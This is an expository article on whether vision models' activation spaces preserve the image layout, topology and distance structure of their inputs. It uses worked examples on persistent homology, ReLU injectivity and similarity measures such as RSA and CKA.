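# Whether Vision Models' Activation Spaces Preserve the Spatial and Relational Structure of Their Inputs

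## What structure an activation space could preserve

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image as input and computes an output such as a label, a caption, a depth map, or a command for a robot arm. The image passes through a series of layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers, one from each unit (the network's counterpart of a neuron). This list is the layer's activation vector for that image. The layer's activation space is the space of all the lists it could produce. It has one dimension per unit, so each image corresponds to a point in it.

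An image has several kinds of structure. Some parts of it are next to each other, it resembles some images more than others, and it usually shows objects at particular positions in a scene, such as a room or a street. Whether a model's activation space preserves an image's structure depends on which kind is meant, because it can preserve one kind without preserving another.

### From pixels to activation vectors

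A digital colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, that makes 150,528 numbers. A computer typically stores them in one long line, row after row, so pixels that are side by side in the image stay together, but a pixel and the one directly beneath it are a whole row apart. The grid exists only in the rule that assigns each entry to a row and a column. A network whose first layer connects every unit to every pixel does not use that rule. It could learn just as well if someone scrambled the pixels of all images in the same way.

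Convolutional networks compute their activations on a grid that follows the image's layout. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, perhaps 3 by 3 pixels, across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the filter's weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a book on models that combine vision and language, writes this as F(i, j) = σ((K ∗ I)(i, j) + b), where I is the image, K the filter, b the constant and σ the nonlinear function. The result is a feature map, a grid whose values are high wherever the image matches the filter's pattern, for instance a vertical edge. A layer has many filters, and stacking their feature maps gives a grid with one activation vector at each position. Deeper layers filter the maps of earlier ones, and pooling steps merge neighbouring cells, so the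 final grid is usually much coarser than the image.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which drops most of this built-in geometry. The model cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224-pixel image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned matrix turns these into a vector called the patch token, whose length is the model's width (768 in the base version and 1,280 in the largest). The network keeps one token per patch throughout and updates it at every layer.

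Each layer updates the tokens mainly by self-attention. It computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the keys of all tokens, turns the matches into weights, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the token. This procedure doesn't depend on the order of the tokens, so shuffling the patches shuffles the outputs without otherwise changing them. The model therefore needs a positional encoding, a signal that marks where each patch sits. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, compare the two main schemes. Absolute encoding adds a learned vector to each patch token once, before the first layer. Rotary encoding instead rotates the queries and keys in every layer, by angles that depend on the patch's row and column.

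A positional encoding need not represent the two-dimensional layout of an image. The original vision transformer numbers the patches from 1 to 196, and before training nothing in the encoding indicates that patch 15 is directly below patch 1. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that convolutional networks have a two-dimensional neighbourhood structure in every layer, whereas their model has to learn all spatial relations between patches from scratch.

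"The activation vector" of an image can thus mean different things. It can be a single patch token with 768 entries, or all 196 tokens of a layer together, which in the base model come to 150,528 numbers, as many as the image had. It can also be the average of the tokens, which is convenient but discards the grid. In *HIVE-Bench*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how this averaging affects robot control. They trained one type of control policy on the patch tokens of various pretrained image encoders and tested it on twelve simulated kitchen tasks. With tokens from DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images without labels, the policy succeeded in 32.28% of attempts. When they replaced each view's tokens with their average and retrained the policy, success fell to 9.94%. Averaging removes local detail as well as location, so the drop does not measure the effect of losing location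 alone.

### What there is to preserve, and where

Image layout means which parts of a two-dimensional image are next to each other. Layout concerns a single image, so in a vision transformer it is natural to compare that image's patch tokens.

Similarity structure describes how close whole inputs, or the values of some property, are to each other. Different measures of closeness can disagree. Shifting a photograph of a striped cat ten pixels to the left changes many pixel values sharply, though the picture still shows the same cat. Dimming the light slightly changes every pixel by very little. Properties also have their own measures of closeness. For example, a line tilted at 179° is only 2° away from a line tilted at 1°, because a line looks the same after half a turn. Anyone who tests whether a model preserves similarity has to state which measure of similarity they mean.

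Scene layout is the arrangement of objects in the three-dimensional world that the picture shows, and it can conflict with image layout. A lamp post and a church tower half a kilometre apart may touch in the picture, and a car behind the lamp post appears in two separate pieces. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots from camera images and written instructions, describes how activations depend on the scene. A state of the world z generates an image x = g(z), and the model maps the image to an activation a = f(x). The model receives information about z only through x, so a fact about the scene may not be recoverable from a.

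On the model's side, order can appear in the distances between activation vectors or in the unit layout, meaning where the units sit on a physical or simulated sheet. The two are independent, and Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) explain why for neurons in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*. The distance between two response patterns is the square root of the summed squared differences across all neurons, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Shuffling the neurons' positions therefore leaves every distance unchanged but destroys any arrangement on the sheet.

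In the visual cortex, neighbouring neurons tend to respond to neighbouring places in the field of view. This property, called retinotopy, concerns how the units are laid out. Convolutional feature maps have a similar layout by design, since every unit has a row and a column. The 768 entries of an ordinary patch token have no such layout, so entry 12 is no closer to entry 13 than to entry 700.

### Four claims

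In the weakest sense, a layer "preserves position" if a predictor that receives only the layer's activations a can recover position. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* defines a property z as readable, relative to a class of predictors and a tolerance ε, if the best predictor γ in the class has an average error of at most ε when predicting z from a. The class matters because a powerful predictor may succeed where a simple one fails. Most researchers use linear predictors of the form γ(a) = Wa + b. A small predictor trained on frozen activations for this purpose is called a probe, and its score means little without controls.

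Another reading is that the layer preserves topology, the structure that survives stretching and bending without tearing or gluing. The exact version requires a homeomorphism, a one-to-one continuous map with a continuous inverse, between the values of the property and the activations. Connectedness and the number of holes (counted by Betti numbers) are then unchanged. Being able to read a property from the activations does not ensure this. If a single unit encodes the direction of a compass needle as a number from 0 to 360, anyone can read the direction off that unit, but the encoding cuts the circle open, so 359° and 1°, which are neighbours on the compass, lie at opposite ends of the unit's range.

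A finite set of images provides no continuous curve to inspect, so researchers need a substitute. In *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, Lin and Kriegeskorte (2023) measure the distances between all pairs of response patterns and link every pair closer than a chosen threshold. The resulting graph records which patterns are neighbours, but not how far apart the others are.

A stronger claim is that the layer preserves distances. A map that preserves all distances is an isometry, though in practice scaling them all by the same factor is acceptable. Researchers often test the weaker condition of how well two distance tables agree, as in representational similarity analysis. An isometry always preserves topology, but a map can preserve topology without being an isometry. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* gives an example in which three units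 respond to a quantity t with the values t, cos t and sin t. The first unit gives t exactly, so a linear probe scores perfectly. As t grows, the activation vector traces a helix, which never crosses itself, so the topology is preserved too. But distances are not preserved, even up to scale, because a very short step in t moves the activation about 1.41 times as far as the step, while a step of 2π moves it exactly 2π.

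None of this shows whether the model uses the structure, meaning that its later processing or output depends on it. The investigator trains the probe, which may pick up information that every later layer ignores. Mannes and colleagues note that decoding a patch's position from a token doesn't show where that information came from or whether the model relies on it. The usual test is an intervention, in which the investigator changes the activations directly and observes the effects downstream. Even then, a model may depend on a piece of information without depending on the geometry of the activations that encode it.

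### A dot on a row of pixels

A very small example separates the four claims. One bright dot moves along a single row of otherwise dark pixels. Each pixel is a unit with value 1 under the dot and 0 elsewhere.

Multiplying each unit's value by its place number and adding the results gives the dot's exact position. But the distances between activations don't reflect how close the dots are. The activations for any two different positions differ by 1 at exactly two units, so the distance between them is √(1 + 1) = √2, or about 1.41, whether the dots are adjacent or at opposite ends of the row.

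Now let each unit respond with 1 to a dot at its own place and with 0.5 to a dot at either adjacent place. Away from the ends of the row, a dot produces the pattern 0.5, 1, 0.5. Moving it one step changes four units by 0.5 each, so the distance between the two patterns is √(4 × 0.25) = 1. Two steps give √2.5, about 1.58, and three steps give √3, about 1.73. At three or more steps the patterns share no active unit, so the distance stops growing. The last column of the table covers a broader version, in which each unit responds with 1, then two thirds, then one third as the dot moves away.

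| Steps between the dots | Raw pixels | Response 1, ½ | Response 1, ⅔, ⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.58 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| 5 or more | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2.05 |

The overlap restores information about which dot positions are neighbours. With a threshold of 1.2 in the middle column, each position links only to those one step away, so the graph is a chain, like the row itself. For raw pixels, every threshold links either all pairs or none. That result depends on which positions are sampled. If the dot can also sit between two pixels and light each at half strength, it lies 0.71 from both whole positions, and the raw pixels also trace an unbroken path. The overlap still doesn't preserve long distances, since dots four steps apart look as different as dots forty steps apart. Broader responses only increase the separation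 at which this happens. A single unit whose value equalled the dot's position number would preserve every distance exactly.

Kriegeskorte and Wei describe the same effect in neurons tuned to the orientation of a line. With narrow tuning, the responses to orientations 30° apart can be as far from each other as the responses to orientations 90° apart. With wide tuning, the distance between responses keeps growing for larger differences in orientation, but the responses to similar orientations move closer together, as in the first row of the table. Similar orientations are then easier to confuse when responses are noisy.

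Shuffling the units leaves every number in the table unchanged, though adjacent dots no longer excite adjacent units. A layer can also preserve position without later layers using it. Suppose the next layer is a single unit that sums all the activity. Away from the ends, the 0.5, 1, 0.5 pattern sums to 2 wherever the dot is, so nothing computed from that sum can distinguish one position from another. A probe on the layer below would still find the dot every time.

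People read a model's internals to monitor, explain or change it, and each purpose relies on a different claim. A successful readout may be enough for monitoring, but changing what a model represents also requires knowing the shape along which its activations vary. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a May 2026 essay from Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, describes a small model that predicts images of a car in a valley. Pushing the model's activations along the curve of car positions moved the car smoothly, while pushing them in a straight line from one position to another garbled the picture.

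## Preserving topology: continuous maps, folds and holes

A layer loses the topology of its inputs if it tears the set of inputs apart or glues different inputs together. Mathematicians have exact conditions for this, and since about 2020 several groups have tried to measure how much trained networks glue inputs together.

### Pieces, loops and cavities

A map is injective, or one-to-one, if it never sends two different points to the same point. A homeomorphism must also be continuous in both directions. Forward continuity rules out tearing, because nearby points stay nearby. Continuity of the inverse rules out gluing that brings distant points together without merging them. For example, a piece of string that includes its left end but lacks the last point on the right can be bent into a circle without any two points coinciding. The points near the missing end then lie beside the left end,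 so a tiny step on the circle can correspond to almost the whole length of the string.

Betti numbers summarise a shape's topology as a list of counts. The first, β₀, is the number of separate pieces, β₁ is the number of independent loops that cannot shrink to a point within the shape, and β₂ is the number of enclosed cavities.

| Shape | Pieces (β₀) | Loops (β₁) | Cavities (β₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
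| Filled disk | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hollow sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Surface of a doughnut | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Five separate disks | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A rubber band lying on a hollow sphere can always contract to a point, so the sphere has no loops, but it encloses a cavity. On a doughnut, one band can run around the ring and another through the hole, and neither can contract to a point.

If the Betti numbers differ before and after a layer, the layer has changed the topology, but equal Betti numbers don't prove that the layer kept different inputs distinct. For example, a layer can shrink a filled disk to a single point, and both have one piece and no holes. A layer can also double the angle of an arrow, sending θ to 2θ. The possible directions form a ring before and after, but every arrow now has the same activation as the arrow that points the opposite way.

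### Finding holes in a cloud of points

Strictly speaking, a thousand activation vectors form a thousand separate pieces with no holes. Persistent homology estimates the shape they were sampled from. It places a ball around every point and grows all the balls at the same rate. When two balls touch, it links their centres. When three points are all linked to each other, it fills in the triangle between them, and it does the same for larger groups. As the balls grow, pieces merge, and loops appear and later fill in. The method records the scales at which each feature appears and vanishes, and draws the interval between them as a bar. Researchers usually interpret long bars as features of the underlying shape and short ones as accidents of sampling.

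For example, twelve points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, like the hours on a clock, are each 0.52 from their neighbours. At any shorter linking distance, they form twelve separate pieces. At 0.52 they join into one piece with one loop. The loop lasts until the linking distance reaches 1.73, when points four hours apart link up and their triangles cover the middle. Without the point at twelve o'clock, the other eleven join into a chain at 0.52 and into a loop at 1.00, which again lasts until 1.73. But the eleven points alone can't show whether the true shape is a closed circle or an open arc whose ends lie near each other.

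*Topology of Deep Neural Networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020) cites a theorem showing that dense enough sampling recovers a shape's true Betti numbers. Balls centered on the samples together have the same Betti numbers as the shape if every point of the shape is close enough to a sample and the balls are small enough for how sharply the shape curves. Few image data sets can meet the sampling condition, because the number of points needed grows rapidly with dimension. A grid with ten points per dimension needs 100 points to cover a square and ten billion to cover a ten-dimensional cube.

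### How a layer flattens and folds

A typical layer computes σ(Wa + b), where a is the incoming activation vector, W is a matrix of weights, b is a constant vector, and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each unit. Adding b only shifts the points, but multiplying by W or applying σ can map different points to the same point.

If W has fewer outputs than inputs, some changes in the input make no difference to the output. ViT-Small/16, the vision transformer that Kapil and Upla (2026) study in *TGO-IV*, turns the 768 numbers of each colour patch into a token of 384 numbers. Many different patches therefore share the same token. This need not matter for photographs, whose patches may fill only a small part of the 768-dimensional space.

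Tanh maps the number line into the interval between −1 and 1. It is continuous and always increasing, so it never gives two inputs the same value. Applied to each unit, it is a homeomorphism onto its image, so a tanh layer maps two different points to the same output only if W does. This holds in exact arithmetic, but on a computer, as Naitzat and colleagues point out, rounding makes tanh of any large number exactly 1.

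ReLU, the rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. When applied to both coordinates of a ring of radius 1 around the origin, it leaves the quarter where both coordinates are positive in place, flattens two quarters onto the axes, and shrinks the last quarter to the origin. The result is still a closed loop, so the Betti numbers haven't changed. If the bias b first moves the ring's centre to (−2, −2), ReLU sends the whole ring to the origin and the loop disappears.

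ReLU can also fold space. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) add up to |x|, so a later layer that adds them maps −3 and 3 to the same value. Naitzat and colleagues show how this helps a classifier with two concentric circles, which no homeomorphism of the plane can make separable by a straight line. The map (x, y) → (|x|, |y|) folds each circle into a quarter arc. If the radii are 1 and 2, x + y is at most 1.41 on the inner arc and at least 2 on the outer one, so a straight line can separate them. They also point out that a classifier can use a third dimension instead, without gluing any points together. If the height is x² + y², the inner circle sits at height 1 and the outer at height 4, so a flat plane separates them and both circles stay whole. A classifier with enough units therefore does not have to destroy topology to separate its classes.

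The idea that successive ReLU layers fold their input space goes back to at least 2014. Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025) devised a measure of this folding in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*. They move in a straight line from one input to another and note which units are on, meaning positive, at each step. Without folding, the number of units that differ from the starting state never falls, so a drop indicates a fold. In their tests on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, a much greater share of the paths between different digits showed folds in larger networks. Such folds don't imply gluing, since two inputs can switch on the same units and still produce different activations.

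### When a network glues nothing together

In *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2025), Beshkov proves that a ReLU network on a compact manifold is a homeomorphism onto its image exactly when it is injective, or one-to-one. A manifold is a shape, such as a curve or a surface, that resembles ordinary flat space up close. Compact here means that it is bounded and includes its own edges, which excludes the string with the missing end. The result holds because ReLU networks are continuous, and a continuous one-to-one map from a compact set into ordinary space always has a continuous inverse. The network can therefore lose topology only by gluing points together. The proof uses only the continuity of ReLU networks, so it also applies to tanh networks.

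In a ReLU network, one can say where the gluing happens. The network divides its input space into flat-sided regions, and within each region the same units stay on, so the network acts as a single linear map plus a constant. Beshkov shows that gluing then has two sources. One is a loss of rank within a region, where the linear map flattens the data onto fewer dimensions, as ReLU did to three quarters of the ring. The other is overlap, where the network maps points from different regions to the same output, as |x| does with the two halves of the line. If the part of the data in each region is convex, with no dents or gaps, flattening does not affect the Betti numbers and only overlap can change them.

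*Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact condition under which a ReLU layer without a bias term is injective, meaning that it never glues different inputs together. For every possible input, the weight vectors of the units whose weighted sum is zero or more must span the whole input space, so that these units together determine the input. The layer therefore needs at least twice as many outputs as inputs. The smallest layers that work pair units with opposite weights, such as ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), so that one of each pair always carries the value. Layers with random Gaussian weights need more outputs: as they grow, the probability that they are injective goes to 0 with 3.3 or fewer outputs per input and to 1 with 10.5 or more.

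These thresholds apply to all possible inputs, but a vision model only has to handle images. Puthawala and colleagues note that a layer can fail the general condition and still be injective on a smaller set. ReLU by itself, for example, is injective on positive inputs because it leaves them unchanged. In *Injectivity of ReLU layers*, Haider, Ehler and Balazs (2024) include the data's domain in the analysis and estimate how large a constant the layer can use before it may stop being injective on that domain. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that checking the general condition is coNP-complete for a single layer, so an efficient method for all cases exists only if P equals NP.

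Injectivity can also be of little practical use. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small factor instead of replacing them with zero, so it never maps two different numbers to the same output. If the factor is close to zero, however, different inputs can produce outputs so close together that noise or rounding hides the difference.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that standard transformer language models almost surely give different prompts different final activations. This result doesn't address the topology of a continuous set of images, because prompts are discrete, with no continuous path between them.

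### Betti numbers from layer to layer

Naitzat and colleagues ran the founding experiment on how trained classifiers change topology. They built three synthetic data sets, each with two entangled classes. The first had nine disks sitting in the holes of a larger disk, the second had nine pairs of interlocked rings, and the third had nine sets of nested spheres. They trained about 1,300 small networks with ReLU, leaky ReLU or tanh activations until they made no errors on the training points and misclassified about 0.01% of new ones. They then followed each class separately through the layers, computing Betti numbers more than 10,000 times in all.

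The numbers of pieces and holes fell sharply, usually to one piece and no holes. In a smaller example, a ReLU network with three units per layer learned to detect five disks in a square. From layer 2 to layer 8, the number of pieces the disks formed was 5, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 1. Across the main experiments, ReLU networks reduced these numbers fastest, while tanh networks were slowest and occasionally increased them. Most of the change came in the later layers. Some of this change was inevitable, because all these networks end in two units. A plane cannot contain an enclosed cavity, so every network had to remove the cavities of the nested spheres by the last layer.

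Naitzat and colleagues also used four real data sets, of which only MNIST consisted of images. The others held measurements of pulsars, banknotes and faulty motors. For MNIST, they reduced each image from 784 pixels to 50 numbers, then trained networks with ten layers of ten units to tell one digit from the rest. The table gives β₀ + β₁ + β₂ for the digit 0 at selected layers.

| Function | Scale | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 |
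|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 199 | 27 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 1.5 | 525 | 408 | 266 | 145 | 88 | 9 |
| tanh | 2.5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| tanh | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

At the finest scale, the ReLU network greatly simplifies the zeros. At the coarsest, there is nothing to simplify, and the tanh network ends with a higher count than it started with. Nobody knows the true Betti numbers of handwritten zeros, so we can't use the input to tell which scale is right. The true numbers were known for the synthetic data, so Naitzat and colleagues chose a scale that gave the correct numbers for the input and kept it for every later layer. They measured distance as the number of steps through a graph of nearest neighbours, which adjusts for stretching, but a scale that works for the input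 may still not work after ten layers of distortion.

Wheeler, Bouza and Bubenik (2021) used a different summary of the same kind of data in *Activation Landscapes as a Topological Summary of Neural Network Performance*. They trained 100 ReLU networks on nine disks within a larger disk and 10 more on MNIST. Topological complexity did not fall steadily from layer to layer, and it tended to rise as training progressed. They say this contradicts the findings of Naitzat and colleagues, and a 2023 survey, *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, makes the same point.

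The two studies measured different things, though. Wheeler and colleagues rescaled each layer's points to a common size and drew a triangular tent over each bar, half as high as the bar is long. Their complexity score is the square root of the total area under the squared tents. Before the square root, a bar's contribution grows with the cube of its length, so one loop that lasts 2.1 times as long as each of nine equal loops outscores all nine together, and the score can rise while the number of loops falls. They also tracked the region around the nine disks, and for MNIST they pooled all ten digits and used a variant of the method that detects branches spreading from the origin. Their results count against the idea that the data becomes steadily simpler in every sense, but they are compatible with a falling number of pieces within a class.

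Beshkov raises a more direct objection, using a method that avoids distances in activation space. He starts with a data set whose topology is known, finds which inputs the network sends to exactly the same activation, glues those together, and counts the remaining holes. In one test, a network produced an open curve whose ends came close without meeting. Persistent homology detected a loop, as it would for the eleven points on the clock, but Beshkov's method did not. He then reran the experiments on disks, rings and spheres with somewhat smaller samples. Persistent homology again showed the quick drop in Betti numbers, but his count fell much more gradually. The early layers seem to have glued few points together but squeezed the shapes until their holes became hard to detect.

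That is good evidence that part of the original drop came from changes in distance. Beshkov's count of gluings may be too low, because he checked only between regions that contained data points. It could also be too high, because the check can match a point that lies in such a region but isn't a possible input. The check also takes too much computation to use on large networks.

### From simpler classes to lost structure

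If simplification discards information about the input, networks that must reconstruct their inputs should simplify later. Shaw, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks*. In a predictive coding network, the layers repeatedly adjust their activations to reduce the difference between predicted and actual activations in neighbouring layers. The same process can run from a label back to an input. Shaw and colleagues trained 30 copies of each of various eight-layer designs on the nine-disk data and computed the average depth at which the pieces merged. Designs that merged them earlier tended to reconstruct inputs less accurately (ρ = −0.58 between merging depth and reconstruction error). Ordinary feedforward networks of the same dimensions merged the pieces 3.6 layers earlier on average than the predictive coding networks.

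The correlation fits the idea that early gluing loses information but doesn't establish it, because larger networks merged the pieces later and may reconstruct better for other reasons. Shaw and colleagues also started each reconstruction from a class label and measured its distance from the nearest training example of that class. A low error therefore means the network can produce a plausible member of the class, which is easier than recovering a particular input. They report no reconstructions for MNIST, where quality was poor or unstable.

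Even a proven link of this kind would not show that classifiers destroy the layout of images. The Betti numbers in these experiments mostly describe a class, such as the set of all handwritten zeros, and they can stay the same while a network discards all information about where things are. For example, the images of the dot moving smoothly along a row of pixels form a path with one piece and no loops. A network that only has to detect the dot can shrink this path to a point, which loses the dot's position but leaves the Betti numbers unchanged. If the network instead bends the path until its two ends touch, it creates a loop but makes only the two end positions indistinguishable.

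In *HOLE*, Athreya and Rosen (2025) apply persistent homology to the activations of samples from many classes at once and count only connected pieces, to see at which layer the classes separate. They argue that a loop within one class describes that class's shape and has no bearing on whether it is separate from the others. A classifier therefore doesn't need to remove such a loop, though it may do so anyway. Beshkov points to neural collapse, a well-documented tendency of classifiers to pull all the activations of a class towards a single point by the end of training. This collapse applies mainly to the last layers. In one of Beshkov's networks, which learned to tell nested spheres apart, the method found overlaps only in the final layer, where 25 units feed into two.

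Researchers have no agreed topology for the set of all images, so they have no baseline for measuring how much of it a model loses. According to Naitzat and colleagues, researchers took many years to work out the topology of a collection of high-contrast patches of just 3 by 3 pixels. The answer, a Klein bottle (a closed surface with no inside or outside), was still disputed in 2020. Naitzat and colleagues considered the topology of the set of all cat pictures far out of reach.

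Kapil and Upla come closest to studying the layout of a single image, because their cloud of points consists of one image's tokens. They trained ViT-Small/16 for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. For one test image, they tracked all 197 tokens, one for each of the 196 patches and one used for classification. As training went on, the tokens joined into one piece at ever smaller linking distances. There were few loops and almost no cavities. The tokens would also join at smaller distances if the cloud simply shrank, and Kapil and Upla warn that 197 points in 384 dimensions are too few to reveal the true topology.

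Even with more points, this would not test layout, because persistent homology treats the tokens as an unlabelled cloud. If two patches exchanged tokens, every bar would stay the same. Two patches of blue sky at opposite edges of a photograph may have nearly identical tokens, while the tokens for a patch of sky and the roof directly below it may be far apart. Testing whether neighbouring patches have neighbouring tokens requires tracking which token belongs to which patch and comparing the distances between tokens with the distances between patches.

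## Preserving distance: comparing patterns of similarity

Comparing distances between tokens with distances between patches is one case of a general method, which compares relations in one space with relations in another. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman gave the reason for this method in 1970, arguing that an internal representation of a square need not itself be square. It only has to be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. They called such a match between two sets of relations a second-order isomorphism, as opposed to a first-order match between an object and its representation.

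The idea suits neural networks because a list of 768 numbers does not resemble a cat in any useful sense. It also avoids a problem with comparing models to brains that Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) raise in *Representational similarity analysis*. Nobody knows which unit of a model corresponds to which neuron, or to which small block of tissue in a brain scan. But if both systems receive the same images, researchers can measure the distance between image 1 and image 2 in each system and compare those distances without matching any units.

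### Two tables and a correlation

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) turns this into a procedure:

1. Choose n inputs.
2. Compute the dissimilarity of every pair in one space. This could be the space of pixels, a known property such as an object's angle, or the activity of a brain area.
3. Compute the dissimilarity of the same pairs in the model's activation space.
4. Both tables are symmetric, with zeros on the diagonal, so take the n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal of each and correlate the two lists.

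A common measure of dissimilarity is 1 minus the correlation between two activation vectors, as the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, describes in its introduction to the method. It is 0 for perfectly correlated patterns, 1 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for exact opposites. This measure ignores the overall strength of a response. If a brighter dot doubles the activation of every unit, the dissimilarity between the bright and the dim dot is 0, so a layer that encodes brightness appears to discard it. Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the two vectors, would be greater than 0 in this case.

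The example of a dot on a row of pixels shows how much the result depends on step 1. In the version with the broadest responses (1, ⅔, ⅓), activation distance stops growing once two dots are five positions apart. For six adjacent positions, the linear correlation between dot distance and activation distance is 0.95. With the same layer and measure, it is 0.47 for forty adjacent positions, because four fifths of the pairs are at least five positions apart and so have the same activation distance. With raw pixels, all activation distances are equal, so the correlation is undefined.

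### Three points on a line

Suppose three inputs A, B and C lie on a line, with B in the middle, at distances of 1 from A to B, 1 from B to C, and 2 from A to C. In the model's activation space, the same distances are 1, 1 and 1.2. Their order is preserved, since the first two are still equal and the third is still the longest. But no rescaling turns 1, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1.2, so the map is not an isometry, even up to scale. The angle at B has changed from 180° to about 74°.

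| Measure | Changes it ignores | Result for the three points | Perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of distances | Anything that keeps the distances in order | 1.00 | 1 |
| Linear correlation of distances | Scaling all distances, or adding a constant to them | 1.00 | 1 |
| Centred kernel alignment | Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling the points | 0.86 | 1 |
| Procrustes alignment | Shifting, rotating or reflecting the points | 0.75 | 0 |

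Neither correlation detects the bend. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the distances. Linear correlation is unaffected by an added constant or a change of scale, and here each model distance is exactly 0.8 plus a fifth of the input distance. Sampling more inputs would not necessarily help. If a layer bends a straight line of inputs into a semicircle, the distances stay in the same order however many inputs are sampled, so the rank correlation remains perfect. Linear correlation falls when the compression is uneven. If input distances of 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 1.1 and 2, the rank correlation is still perfect, but the linear correlation drops to 0.91. RSA studies use both kinds, so "the similarity structure matches" can refer to a rank correlation or a linear one.

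Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a way to compare network layers. For each unit, subtract its average over all inputs. Then fill a table K with the dot products between the activation vectors of every pair of inputs, and a table L in the same way for the other space. In its simplest, linear form, the score is the cosine of the angle between the two tables:

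CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA runs from 0 to 1. Rotating the activation space doesn't change dot products, so CKA doesn't depend on which unit carries which information. It does change if one direction is stretched more than the others. A measure that ignored every invertible linear change would ignore too much, even though the next layer's weights could undo such a change. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any such measure gives the same score to all layers whose activations are linearly independent across the inputs, which is possible whenever a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. A study that combines all the tokens of a vision transformer's layer could easily have more units than inputs, even with many thousands of images.

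Keeping the scale of each direction can obscure spatial structure. As Kornblith and colleagues point out, distances between inputs depend mainly on the directions in which activations vary most. If activations spread ten times as far between object categories as between object positions, category contributes a hundred times as much to the squared distances. A layer could then preserve the arrangement of positions perfectly and still score poorly against a table of positions, or lose that arrangement and still closely match another layer. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that duplicating features or scaling them unequally can also lower CKA and RSA scores, even between networks whose essential features correspond exactly.

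Procrustes alignment compares the points directly. It centres both clouds, rotates or reflects one until it lies as close as possible to the other, and adds up the squared distances left between matching points. For the three points, this sum is 0.75, compared with a total squared spread of 2 in the original line. In this form it is the strictest of the four, since even a perfect copy at twice the size leaves a gap. Many researchers therefore scale both clouds to the same size first.

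### Distance through space and distance along a surface

All these measures use straight lines through activation space, so they can miss distances along a curved surface. A Swiss roll, which is a flat sheet rolled into a spiral, is an example. Two points one full turn apart, at distances 5 and 6 from the centre of the roll, are 1 apart in a straight line but about 35 apart along the sheet. Rolling the sheet changes most of the straight-line distances between its points but none of the distances along it.

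Likewise, the helix from the first section fails the test for isometry with straight-line distances but passes, up to scale, with distances measured along the curve. That length is always exactly √2 times the change in t.

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, propose metric similarity analysis, which compares surfaces using distances measured along them. Suppose an object's horizontal and vertical positions vary in an image. At each position, the first column of a matrix J is the change in the activation vector when the object shifts very slightly sideways, and the second is the change when it shifts very slightly upwards. The product G = JᵀJ then gives the length of any tiny step along the surface, regardless of how the surface curls through activation space.

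To compare two networks at one position, the method finds the directions in which the first network stretches the surface most and least relative to the second. The squared ratios of stretching in these directions are λ₁ (most) and λ₂ (least), and the difference between the networks is 1 − √(λ₂/λ₁). The final score is the average difference over all positions. For example, if one network's activations move equally far for sideways and upward shifts, and another's move three times as far for sideways ones, the difference is 1 − √(1/9), or about 0.67.

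If the second network instead moves its activations three times as far in every direction, the difference is 0. It is still 0 if the factor is three in one part of the image and fifty in another, because the formula cancels the scale separately at each position. The standard version thus compares only the relative lengths of movements in different directions along the surface. A single property, such as the position of a dot on a row, gives only one direction, so any two smooth curves count as identical as long as the activations keep changing as the dot moves. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino note that other formulas for comparing the matrices G can replace theirs, and some of these keep the scale.

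In the main test, small networks with one hidden layer learned to sort the points of a square into classes. Networks that start with small weights tend to learn features of the task, while networks that start with large weights stay close to their random starting point. The two kinds were almost identical under Procrustes alignment, but under metric similarity analysis they were much less alike than two networks of the same kind started from different random weights. The networks with small initial weights had warped the square so that points gathered around the class centres.

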